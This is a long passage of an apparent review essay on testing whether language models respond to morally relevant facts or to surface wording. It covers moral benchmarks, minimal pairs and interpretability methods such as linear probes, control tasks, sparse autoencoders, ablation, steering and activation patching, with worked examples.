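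The virtue format has stayed harder. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, built a Japanese dataset using the same methods as ETHICS and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on it. The model scored 94.3% on commonsense morality and 44.5% on virtue. Much of that gap comes from the scoring, since the virtue part requires all five answers to be correct. If the errors were independent, a model that was right about 85% of individual traits would get all five right about 44% of the time. The data also differ from those in ETHICS, so this isn't a direct update of the ETHICS results.

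GPT-4o's mistakes on the commonsense part may be more revealing than its score. It judged as unacceptable both "shopping without leaving any child in the car in midsummer" and recommending sweet and sour pork to a colleague with a shrimp allergy. Both sentences contain words that usually accompany a serious wrong, and the detail that makes each action harmless is easy to miss. Reliance on surface statistics would produce errors like these, but careless reading could too, and Takeshita and Rzepka picked these examples from a small minority of failures.

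### Delphi and the judgments of the crowd

Workers' labels set the standard of correctness for ETHICS and for Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues grant that Delphi models common ethical intuitions well, but they deny that this amounts to moral competence. They compare Delphi to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions, and would therefore repeat the common mistake of thinking that division always makes a number smaller.

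In 2022, Talat and colleagues criticised the practice of learning ethics from crowd-workers. Their complaint, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar summarise it in *Beyond Verdicts*, is that the workers don't represent the people the judgments affect. Takeshita and Rzepka cite the same critics when they warn that their own labels don't necessarily show which actions are right.

This criticism raises another possibility, that a model is responding to what a certain group of workers would approve of, rather than to need or the word "elderly". When the workers are wrong, their approval doesn't match the moral reasons. In Huckleberry Finn's town, annotators would have labelled helping Jim escape as stealing, and a model trained on their labels could have scored very well.

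### Cases that come with the answer marked

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one of the papers test verdicts, and 52 compare those verdicts with some reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd-workers. Only 23 test moral sensitivity, the ability to identify which facts of a case matter, and some of those test it indirectly. About half ask models to justify their verdicts, but none investigates whether the verdict rested on the justification given.

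They mainly object that nearly all the papers use cases in which somebody has already picked out the morally relevant facts. They describe this as doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. They found one possible exception, in which the model has to extract those facts from a raw stream of information.

In the earlier version of their paper, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) describe how writers signal the answer in short moral stories. Writers leave out background clutter and keep details whose moral importance is unmistakable. They use loaded verbs like "steal", "lie" and "save" to show what is at stake, and end by asking for a verdict. Readers expect a storyteller to mention only what matters, so any detail included looks relevant. A model could learn these patterns instead of learning what matters, and it might do well simply by treating every detail in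 the story as important.

Kilov and colleagues tested this with two experiments. In the first, they gave 12 cases from published datasets to six language models and to people without training in philosophy. Both groups had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any missing information. Then 590 raters compared the answers two at a time.

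The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded language and, according to the earlier version of the paper, deliberately included irrelevant details. They added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new raters.

Kilov and colleagues turned the comparisons into a score β for each system, with the ordinary people's answers set at zero. Under this kind of model, raters prefer a system's answer to a person's with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). A score of 0.33 means they prefer the system's answer about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means about 41%. The table gives the scores for identifying relevant features.

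| System | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not included | No significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than the ordinary people on any of the five tasks in the first experiment. In the second, three models did worse at identifying relevant features, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing them. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. Their weakness therefore seems to be picking out what matters, which a test made of tidy cases would not reveal.

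The reversal is suggestive, but its cause is unclear. The new cases differed from the published ones in wording, in the amount of clutter, and in whether they could have appeared in the models' training data, and any of these differences could explain the drop. The raters also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. Kilov and colleagues chose the best human answers before the comparison, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person would give, and they acknowledge that raters may have responded to style. They also used GPT-4o to rewrite the new cases, which might have helped GPT-4o. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

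Even a clear result would only show which morally relevant features models can list when asked. The shopping question doesn't include that request, and a model's advice in response may depend on something other than those features.

Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes a study that looked for moral sensitivity using a method from the researchers Hanselmann and Tanner, in which participants face trade-offs and report how difficult they find them. Some trade-offs set a sacred value against a secular one, such as workers' safety against profit, while routine ones involve two secular values. Comparing people's difficulty ratings as well as their decisions gives a fuller picture of them. But a language model's report of difficulty is also text, and could follow the same cues as its verdict.

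### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, addressed this worry in *Nature* in February 2026. They call it the facsimile problem, because a convincing copy of moral reasoning may look just like the real thing. In UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher and co-author Joshua May distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

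Models have been trained on most published moral test questions and the commentary on them, so the *Nature* paper calls for new, adversarial questions. A good one would lead a model to a wrong answer if it were guessing the expected one. The paper gives the example of a case in which artificial insemination leaves a family with very confusing relationships.

*Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two versions of a similar case. A man and his wife want a child, but he is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, the man's father agrees to help but insists on having sex with the wife, and asks her to keep it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent and full disclosure. A model that reacts to the combination of a father, his son's wife and a baby might condemn both, while someone attending to deceit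 and consent would distinguish them.

This pair exposes the first kind of mistake well, but it isn't a minimal pair. The clinic version also contains reassuring words like "licensed" and "consent", so a model could give the right verdicts by responding to their tone. To rule that out, a researcher might add a version in which the clinic is licensed and the paperwork mentions consent, but somebody forged the husband's signature.

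Haas and colleagues also propose changing many details of each question, some of which matter morally and some of which don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but fine when it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Both kinds of change are necessary, because a model that always condemns lying will pass every test that changes only the day, and a model that changes its answer whenever it is given a new detail may pass the test about the party.

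The format of the question should vary too. UAB Reporter quotes the paper on a case where models gave opposite answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a brief open-ended response instead of a choice from a list. The moral facts hadn't changed, so the format must have affected the answer.

### Isn't everything a network learns statistical?

An obvious objection to this contrast starts from Imbue's description of language models as complex statistical models of language, which estimate how likely each next token is. If that is all they are, a model that tracks need is using statistics just as much as one that tracks the word "elderly", because what it learned about need came only from patterns in text.

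A network that learns largely from statistical patterns in data need not respond only to surface statistics. What it responds to depends on which property its output follows when two properties that often occur together, such as age and need, do not. A network can learn to follow either one from data. If a model advises carrying the bags for a 24-year-old man with his wrist in plaster, but not for an elderly neighbour who enjoys the exercise, it is following need in these cases. Children also learn from examples, and nobody concludes that a kind adult responds only to those examples.

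Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model to score how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. In one example, it gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. The amount in the cup is the same, so the difference in score came from the wording rather than the situation.

On a more careful version of the objection, need may itself be just a complicated pattern of words. A model might start with "elderly", add "can't" and "stairs", then learn thousands of exceptions and combinations until it gets nearly every case right. Whether such a pattern could ever capture need completely is close to the dispute over shapelessness. The practical question is how the model behaves on cases unlike those it learned from. The more closely its cues track what makes someone need help, and the less they respond to anything else, the weaker the complaint that they are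 "only" surface statistics. So the difference between responding to need and responding to surface statistics can be one of degree, and a model may track need closely when someone needs help with shopping but hardly at all when someone is lonely.

### What behaviour leaves open

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that changing a name changed BERT-base's verdict on a sentence about advising a woman to have her ovaries sterilised "to improve the gene pool". The model gave a 55% probability that this was clearly wrong when the woman was called Lauren, and 46% when she was called Ruth. The comparison shows that the name affected the verdict but not how, and they concluded that work on model transparency was needed.

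Passing a minimal pair is harder to interpret than failing one. A failure shows that the model wasn't following the changed property, at least in that case. A pass rules out only the alternative explanations that predicted a failure. The machine that Vijayaraghavan and Badea imagined, which passes by memorising examples, would agree with a model that tracks need on every case tested. New questions would expose that machine, but a subtler imitation could pass those too, because any finite test leaves untested messages on which the imitation and the model that tracks need might differ.

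Testing every possible message still wouldn't settle what happens inside. Let n be 1 if the neighbour needs help and 0 if she doesn't, and let w be 1 if the message contains "elderly" and 0 if it doesn't. Two imaginary models each compute a score and recommend carrying the bags if it is above 0.5:

direct model: score = n

correcting model: score = w + c, where c = n − w

The correcting model starts with w, the value for the word, and adds a correction, c. For the man of 24 with his wrist in plaster, w is 0 and c is 1, so the model recommends help. For the elderly neighbour who carries her own shopping for the exercise, w is 1 and c is −1, so it doesn't. Since c is n − w, the sum w + c always equals n, and the two models give the same advice for every message.

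People can differ in a similar way. One person sees that the neighbour is struggling and goes to help. Another thinks "old, so helpless" every time, checks whether it is true, and corrects himself if it isn't. This difference may never appear in what they do. McDowell describes this sort of difference when he contrasts a reason that a virtuous person has silenced with one that is merely outweighed.

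The difference could matter as soon as somebody changes the model. If further training wiped out c, the correcting model would rely on the word alone. Its accuracy would fall to 50% on the balanced test, but it would still give the right advice on 95% of the ordinary messages, so its owners might not notice. The direct model has no such correction, so it could not fail this way. The owners could not have told which model they had from the advice it gave before the change.

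## Finding moral information in hidden states

We could distinguish the direct model from the correcting model only by examining their hidden states, but those states come with no labels. Researchers most often read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's hidden states without changing the model.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states contain information about a neighbour's need. She writes several hundred messages and labels each one 1 if the neighbour needs help and 0 if not. She runs every message through the model and saves the hidden state h from one layer, taking either the last position or an average over the whole message. A linear probe then turns h into a probability:

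p(need) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here w contains one weight for each entry of h, b shifts the threshold, and σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Training compares p with the labels and adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the error. The probe receives the hidden states and labels but never the messages.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, a hidden state of (2, 1) scores 2.0 − 1 = 1.0, which gives a 73% probability of need. A hidden state of (−1, 0.5) scores −1.2, which gives 23%. The probe's direction is w scaled to length 1.

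The researcher keeps some messages out of training and tests the probe on those. High accuracy shows that the hidden states carry information about the label and that a weighted sum is enough to read it. Low accuracy is less conclusive, because the hidden states could carry the information in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

Even high accuracy doesn't show which property a probe is detecting. On ordinary messages, a probe that detects only the word "elderly" would do as well as the word-only model did. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) give a real example in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, using sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none with negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell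 from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had been detecting something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning to compute a property itself. Hidden states preserve most of the input, so a powerful enough probe with enough training examples could detect almost any property of a message, including ones the model never computed.

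Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on an early language model called ELMo. For comparison, they built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and using that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

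A researcher can adapt the same idea to the shopping messages. She might use 1,000 messages that mention 50 occupations, with 20 messages for each, half of them about a neighbour in need. For the control task, she tosses a coin for each occupation and labels all 20 of its messages with the result, so every message that mentions a plumber might get a 1 and every message that mentions a teacher a 0. She trains two probes on 800 messages and tests them on the other 200.

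| Hypothetical probe | Accuracy on need | Accuracy on coin tosses | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 61% | 32 |
| With an extra hidden layer | 94% | 91% | 3 |

The larger probe is slightly better at reading need, but it can also store an arbitrary label for nearly every occupation. It could likewise store the fact that "plaster", "stairs" and "can't" tend to go with need, so its 94% may show only that the hidden states preserve the words of the message. The linear probe's 93% is better evidence about the model. Even a probe that memorised every training label would average only 95% on the control task if one test message in ten mentioned an occupation missing from the training messages, because it would have to guess on those.

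Hewitt and Liang's results followed this pattern. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. When they shrank that hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the control task dropped to 80.6%, while accuracy on parts of speech barely changed. Which layer of ELMo looked better also depended on the measure. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

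*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to control tasks, in which a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb. This makes the task unlike real language and easy for a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that was the least selective on a control task but the most selective on other evidence, and questions whether a random task keeps the model's hidden states from helping the probe. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but a selectivity score is best treated as a rough guide to how much a probe could have memorised.

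Selectivity also can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties even when their main task doesn't need them. A language model is trained to predict all kinds of text, so it may encode whether a neighbour can manage her bags because that affects what a story about her is likely to say next. And since each layer only adds to the hidden state, information can stay there long after the model last needed it.

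### Six moral directions in one family of models

The most detailed recent attempt to map moral information with probes uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological framework that Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. It holds that human moral judgment draws on a handful of innate foundations, usually listed with their violations: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and, as a later addition, liberty and oppression. In the theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. The foundations are areas of moral concern rather than virtues. Care comes closest to what a generous person notices about the neighbour, but it covers cruelty as well as need.

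In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each of the six foundations. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Reblitz-Richardson compared it with a larger version and with OLMoE, a variant that sends each token through only some of its parts. None of the three had received the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

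Each foundation had 40 minimal pairs, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generated candidate pairs from handwritten examples, and automatic filters removed the weak ones. The probe for each foundation was trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other 8. All six probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, and all did well from the earliest layer on. But each probe was tested on only 16 sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%.

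Reblitz-Richardson was more interested in how the six directions relate to one another. The cosine of two directions of length 1 is their dot product. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposing ways. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6. An average cosine close to 1 would mean the model has only a general detector for moral content, which the paper calls collapse. An average near 0 would mean the six directions are unrelated, which it calls isolation. An average in between would mean the directions are distinct but share a component. The paper calls this integration and describes it as a precondition for moral reasoning.

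| Directions in OLMo-2 1B | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts, all compared with one shared set of neutral sentences | 0.53 |
| Six moral foundations, each sentence with its own neutral partner | 0.26 |
| Six moral foundations before any training | 0.06 |
| Six non-moral concepts, each sentence with its own neutral partner | 0.013 |

The non-moral concepts were sentiment, register (roughly, formality), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. When Reblitz-Richardson built pairs for these concepts in the same way as the moral pairs, the resulting directions had almost nothing in common. The figure of 0.53 shows that a shared set of neutral sentences can by itself make unrelated concepts look alike, a problem the moral pairs avoid.

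The directions didn't fall into the two groups that the theory predicts. Care and sanctity, which belong to different groups, were the most consistent pairing. But this is weak evidence against the theory, because the test could not have produced a significant result even if the directions had grouped exactly as predicted. Six foundations can split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The actual p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80.

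Another experiment used 300 dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations, then measured how much of each probe's direction lay in the plane through the directions of its two foundations. The average was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for planes through two foundations that the dilemma didn't involve. The two foundations contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment".

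That conclusion goes too far. A sentence that mentions both a patient in agony and a hospital protocol will probably have something in common with sentences about care and sentences about authority, whether or not the model represents a conflict between them. The probes were also trained only to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, so the labels would not have led a probe to a verdict about the nurse, even if the model had represented one. About 88% of each dilemma's direction lay outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder encodes the conflict, but elsewhere in the paper attributes it to style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the other sentences are plain statements.

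### Does the geometry show understanding?

Reblitz-Richardson presents the six directions as evidence of a step from detecting moral content towards understanding it. There are several reasons to doubt this, starting with the amount of data. Each probe had 64 training sentences and 2,049 numbers to adjust. Fitting the labels exactly means solving 64 equations, one for each sentence:

w · hᵢ + b = +1 or −1

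With 2,049 unknowns, these equations almost always have a solution, whichever sentences get +1. Even if the researcher labeled the sentences by tossing coins, a probe would still separate them perfectly, so success on the training sentences is not evidence that the hidden states contain moral information.

Accuracy on new sentences is more informative, because a probe trained on coin-toss labels would get only about half of them right. The same procedure gave 51% on the untrained network, so training the network did add something for the probes to find. The excess of unknowns is mainly a problem for the directions, because many different values of w separate 64 sentences, and the cosines in the table depend on which one the training procedure reaches.

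Reblitz-Richardson checked for this by retraining each probe on 200 random resamples of its pairs. In the later layers, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original. But each resample contains about 20 of the original 32 pairs, so some of this agreement comes from the overlap.

A tougher check used 30 short scenarios written by other researchers and sorted by foundation by human raters. Reblitz-Richardson used the same method to compute directions from these scenarios and from the original pairs in the larger OLMo model. Directions for the same foundation were less similar across the two sets (cosines between 0.07 and 0.21) than directions for different foundations were within the original set (average cosine about 0.41). Noise must explain part of this, since each foundation had only five of the new scenarios, but much of what the directions capture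 may be specific to the sentences used to compute them.

A language model wrote those sentences, and its style may have differed between the moral sentences and their neutral partners. If it used stronger verbs whenever it wrote about wrongdoing, all six probes could have picked up on them. Filtering for giveaway keywords wouldn't remove every such difference. The human-written scenarios partly address this concern, since their directions also had positive cosines with one another. However, Reblitz-Richardson compared them with a shared set of neutral sentences, the same design that produced 0.53 for unrelated concepts.

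Emotion is a more serious alternative explanation, because sentences about cruelty, betrayal and oppression tend to be upsetting and their neutral partners don't. A direction for upsetting content would therefore appear in all six probes. The non-moral comparison doesn't rule this out, because there is no reason to expect tense, number and grammaticality to have anything in common. A better comparison would use six kinds of emotional but morally neutral event, such as a bereavement, a storm and a lost pet. If their directions also had an average cosine of about 0.26, the shared component would not be specific to morality. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study leaves this open and names a similar control that it didn't include.

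In the earliest layer, the probes were already accurate and the average cosine was 0.22, not far below its later values. At that point the model has done little to combine the words of a sentence, so the probes may be relying largely on vocabulary. Training on ordinary text would place "betrayed" near "cheated" whether or not the model represents who betrayed whom.

Even without these problems, the probes wouldn't answer the shopping question, because they contrast a moral sentence with a neutral one. A probe for need would have to contrast a neighbour who can't manage with one who can. The study falls well short of showing understanding, but it does establish that training gives these models information from which a weighted sum can pick out sentences about several areas of moral concern, and that the directions for those areas aren't all the same.

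### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only a property that someone has labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers hope that these few will correspond to things a person could recognise in the text, such as a mention of stairs or a request for advice.

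*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) sets out a common version of the method, which it uses on a network trained on brain recordings. Applied to a language model's hidden state h, it works as follows:

1. The encoder computes an activation for every feature, a number for how strongly h appears to contain it.
2. The autoencoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to 0.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction fᵢ by its activation aᵢ and adds up the results, along with a fixed offset c:

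ĥ = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ + c

4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

Features outnumber the entries in the hidden state, often many times over. In a toy example, the hidden state has two entries, and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no offset. If the encoder simply takes dot products, a hidden state of (1.3, 1.6) gives activations of 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06. With k = 1, only the third activation is kept, and the decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.24, 1.65), so one activation recovers both entries with little loss.

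A trained autoencoder's features have no labels, so researchers label each one by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Doing this by hand is too slow for many thousands of features, so a second language model often proposes the labels. Researchers can then score each label by how well it predicts the feature's activation on other passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, relied on automated interpretation.

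Labels based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly can mislead. If those passages all describe someone helping an old person up the stairs, "helping someone in need" would be a natural label, but so would "old people" or "stairs". A feature labelled "moral judgment" might respond to little besides the word "morally". Such a label also doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, because it only describes what the passages have in common.

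Research also casts doubt on the scores themselves. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap and colleagues, applied autoencoders to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The usual measures of how interpretable features are did not distinguish these networks from trained ones. One likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different vectors. A feature can then activate reliably on "elderly" and earn a good score for a label that mentions old people, even though the pattern comes from the text and not from anything the network learned.

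Other work has raised doubts about what autoencoders add. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that components the model already has are nearly as easy to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the method beats random baselines. Features can still be useful for finding candidates, but a feature with a persuasive label like "neighbour in need" is only a candidate. A fair test would run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model to see whether an equally persuasive feature appears.

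### When information counts as representation

Probes and autoencoders both find information, and information is common. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even when no mind or system interprets them. On this paper's account, a state that carries information is a representation only if the system's later operations are sensitive to what the state is about.

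*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns this idea into three testable conditions. The hidden states must carry information about a property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the hidden states must be able to misrepresent the property.

Suppose a researcher thinks she has found a hidden state that represents whether the neighbour needs help. To show that the state contains this information, she needs a probe that can read it accurately from the state when the model is given new messages. She then has to intervene to test whether the model uses the information. She takes the message about the 24-year-old man with his wrist in plaster and changes the hidden state so that probes can no longer detect whether he needs help, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model was using the information, its advice should get worse.

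The last condition matters most for explaining mistakes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its hidden state marks "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the hidden state so that it marks "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The same test works for the neighbour who carries her own shopping for the exercise. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability to the advice to take her bags, and a probe gives an 80% probability that she needs help. The researcher corrects the hidden state until probes give 5%. If the probability of the bad advice falls to 20%, the state was misrepresenting her as someone who needs help, and this explains much of the error. If it stays at 70%, the bad advice came from something else, perhaps the word "elderly" or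 the kindly tone of the message. The state can misrepresent her need only if it is connected with need in at least some messages, since otherwise it isn't about need.

It is hard to change the information about one property in a hidden state without affecting others, because the state carries information about many properties at once. Changing the information about need may also change the information about age. Harding suggests training probes for the other properties and checking that their readings stay roughly the same. Nobody can check every property, so a researcher has to choose the ones that might plausibly explain the output. In the neighbour example, these would include her age, the tone of the message and whether the action sounds praiseworthy. If no intervention can change need and age separately, Harding thinks there may be no fact about which of them the state represents. She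 also treats representation as a matter of degree.

Philosophers disagree about some of these conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to information and use but leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something doesn't explain success or failure on its own. That seems right, since a model can misread the neighbour's situation and still give good advice by luck. Testing whether a model can misrepresent is still useful in moral cases, because it helps to distinguish a model that misjudged who needs help from one that never took need into account. *Use and usability* (2026) comes close to Harding on use, arguing that information held in readable form by one part of a system may not count as a representation if no other part receives it.

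Herrmann and Levinstein propose a different list of conditions, designed for beliefs. They require a state that marks sentences as true or false to meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. With a little adjustment, these conditions also apply to need.

| Condition | What a state for "the neighbour needs help" should do | A result that would count against it |
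|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Give the right reading in clear cases, where nobody would dispute who needs help | It misses the man with his wrist in plaster |
| Coherence | Give the same reading for "she can't manage the bags" and "the bags are too much for her", and the opposite reading for "she can manage them" | The reading changes with the wording |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way for heavy shopping, illness, debt and loneliness | It works only when the message mentions stairs |
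| Use | Affect the advice in the way that need should affect it | The advice stays the same when a researcher reverses the reading |

Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed the coherence condition, which is easy to test. The test can help even when nobody knows whether a neighbour needs help, because two descriptions of the same neighbour should get the same reading either way. Coherence isn't enough by itself, since a state that tracked her age rather than her need could be just as consistent.

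Requiring uniformity is more debatable for need than for truth. If the things that count as needing help share no descriptive pattern, as the shapelessness thesis would suggest, a model might track need well using several states, perhaps one for physical difficulty and another for loneliness. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that makes a representation useful to researchers, and they allow that a model could track truth without any single state that represents it. The same is true of need, so a lack of uniformity would make the state harder to study but wouldn't show that the model fails to track need.

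Use also becomes more complicated. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest speaker and a deceiver both do better with true beliefs but act on them very differently, so a researcher has to know what a model is doing before she can predict how a changed belief will affect its output. Similarly, reversing the reading of need should change the advice about heavy shopping but make little difference for the man who wants to empty his sister's bank account, since her claim to the money decides that case. A researcher who tested only cases like his might wrongly conclude that need doesn't affect the model's advice.

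Researchers have begun to apply these standards to truth. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models on all four conditions. They report that large models did well on accuracy and that pushing hidden states along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training probes on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

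Reblitz-Richardson's care direction does less well on the same list. It separates moral sentences from neutral ones. It still ranks the moral sentence higher in most pairs when the sentences are stories instead of plain statements, which is some evidence of uniformity. Reblitz-Richardson reports no test of coherence, such as a comparison between "he hit her" and "he did not hit her". A few experiments remove or add the directions, but they don't include a comparison with arbitrary directions, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts that they don't establish use.

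## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about a neighbour's need, but the model's advice may not depend on that information. To test this, researchers change the model's internal activity while it processes a message and see whether the output changes. They can remove part of that activity (ablation), add to it (steering), or replace it with activity recorded from another message (activation patching).

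### How the three interventions work

Suppose v is a direction of length 1 that seems to stand for need. To ablate it, a researcher runs the message about the man with his wrist in plaster and records how likely the model is to advise helping him. She then runs the message again, but at one layer she removes the part of the hidden state that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The later layers run as usual on the altered state. With v = (0.6, 0.8), a hidden state of (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0 on v. Some researchers instead set the score to its average over many messages, because 0 may be an unusual value.

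A researcher can use ablation to test whether the model needs a piece of information, by removing it and checking whether the model still advises help. Removing almost anything can damage a model, so she should also remove a random direction and check that this does less damage. If the advice doesn't change, the result is also hard to interpret, because the information may exist in a second place or another component may take over. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that language models have backup components that become active only when a researcher disables another component.

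Ablation can distinguish the direct model from the correcting model, although both give the same advice for every message. If a researcher sets the need state to 0 in the direct model, the model never recommends carrying the bags. If she sets the correction to 0 in the correcting model, the model recommends carrying them for every elderly neighbour and for nobody else.

Steering adds some of the direction to the hidden state:

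h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how much of v is added. With α = 1, the state (2, 1) becomes (2.6, 1.8), and its score on v rises from 2 to 3. A researcher might add v to the model's state for a message about a neighbour who can manage her bags. If the model now advises carrying them, adding v was sufficient to change the advice for that message. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on v, since adding a large amount of v may change the advice through a mechanism that the model never uses for ordinary messages.

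Activation patching uses two messages, ideally a minimal pair:

1. The researcher runs the message about a neighbour who can't manage her bags and saves the activity of one component, such as an attention head.
2. She runs the message about a neighbour who can manage. The model gives "help" a score of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the neighbour who can't.
3. She runs the message without need again, but replaces that component's activity with the saved activity. The score for "help" is now 0.65.

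The share of the difference that this component carries is:

(0.65 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 75%

The exact share depends on the scale. If the scores are probabilities and she converts them to log odds, as many researchers do, the same result comes to about 72%. The shares of different components also needn't add up to 100%. If two heads carry the same information and either can change the advice, each might get a share of 75%.

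This patch tests whether the component is sufficient to change the advice when everything else stays the same. To test necessity, the researcher copies in the other direction, from the message without need into the message with need. If the score falls only from 0.8 to 0.75, the model can mostly do without this component. Neither test can separate properties that change together. If only the message about need contains the word "can't", the component may encode that word rather than need.

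A researcher can also patch a single direction by moving the hidden state along v until its score on v matches the score from the other message, without changing the rest of the state. If v is (0.6, 0.8), the state with need is (2, 1), and the state without it is (−1, 0.5), their scores are 2.0 and −0.2. The patched state is (−1, 0.5) + 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.32, 2.26).

### Steering moral directions in 14 models

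*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applied steering to moral judgment in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The 14 were seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions. The study covered five of the six moral foundations, leaving out liberty.

For each foundation, Yu and colleagues collected more than 200 one-sentence scenarios. Psychologists had written some of them, and a language model wrote the rest, which human experts then reviewed. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each scenario and computed a direction from the difference of two means:

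v = (mean hidden state for the foundation) − (mean hidden state for the comparison scenarios)

They scaled the result to length 1. The comparison scenarios for steering described breaches of social norms, which are unconventional but not immoral. Using these scenarios helps remove whatever moral violations share with other odd behaviour.

In one of the care scenarios, a teenager laughs at someone fumbling with their groceries. A direction computed from scenarios like this may track the teenager's cruelty more than the other person's need for help, so it isn't quite the right direction for the shopping question.

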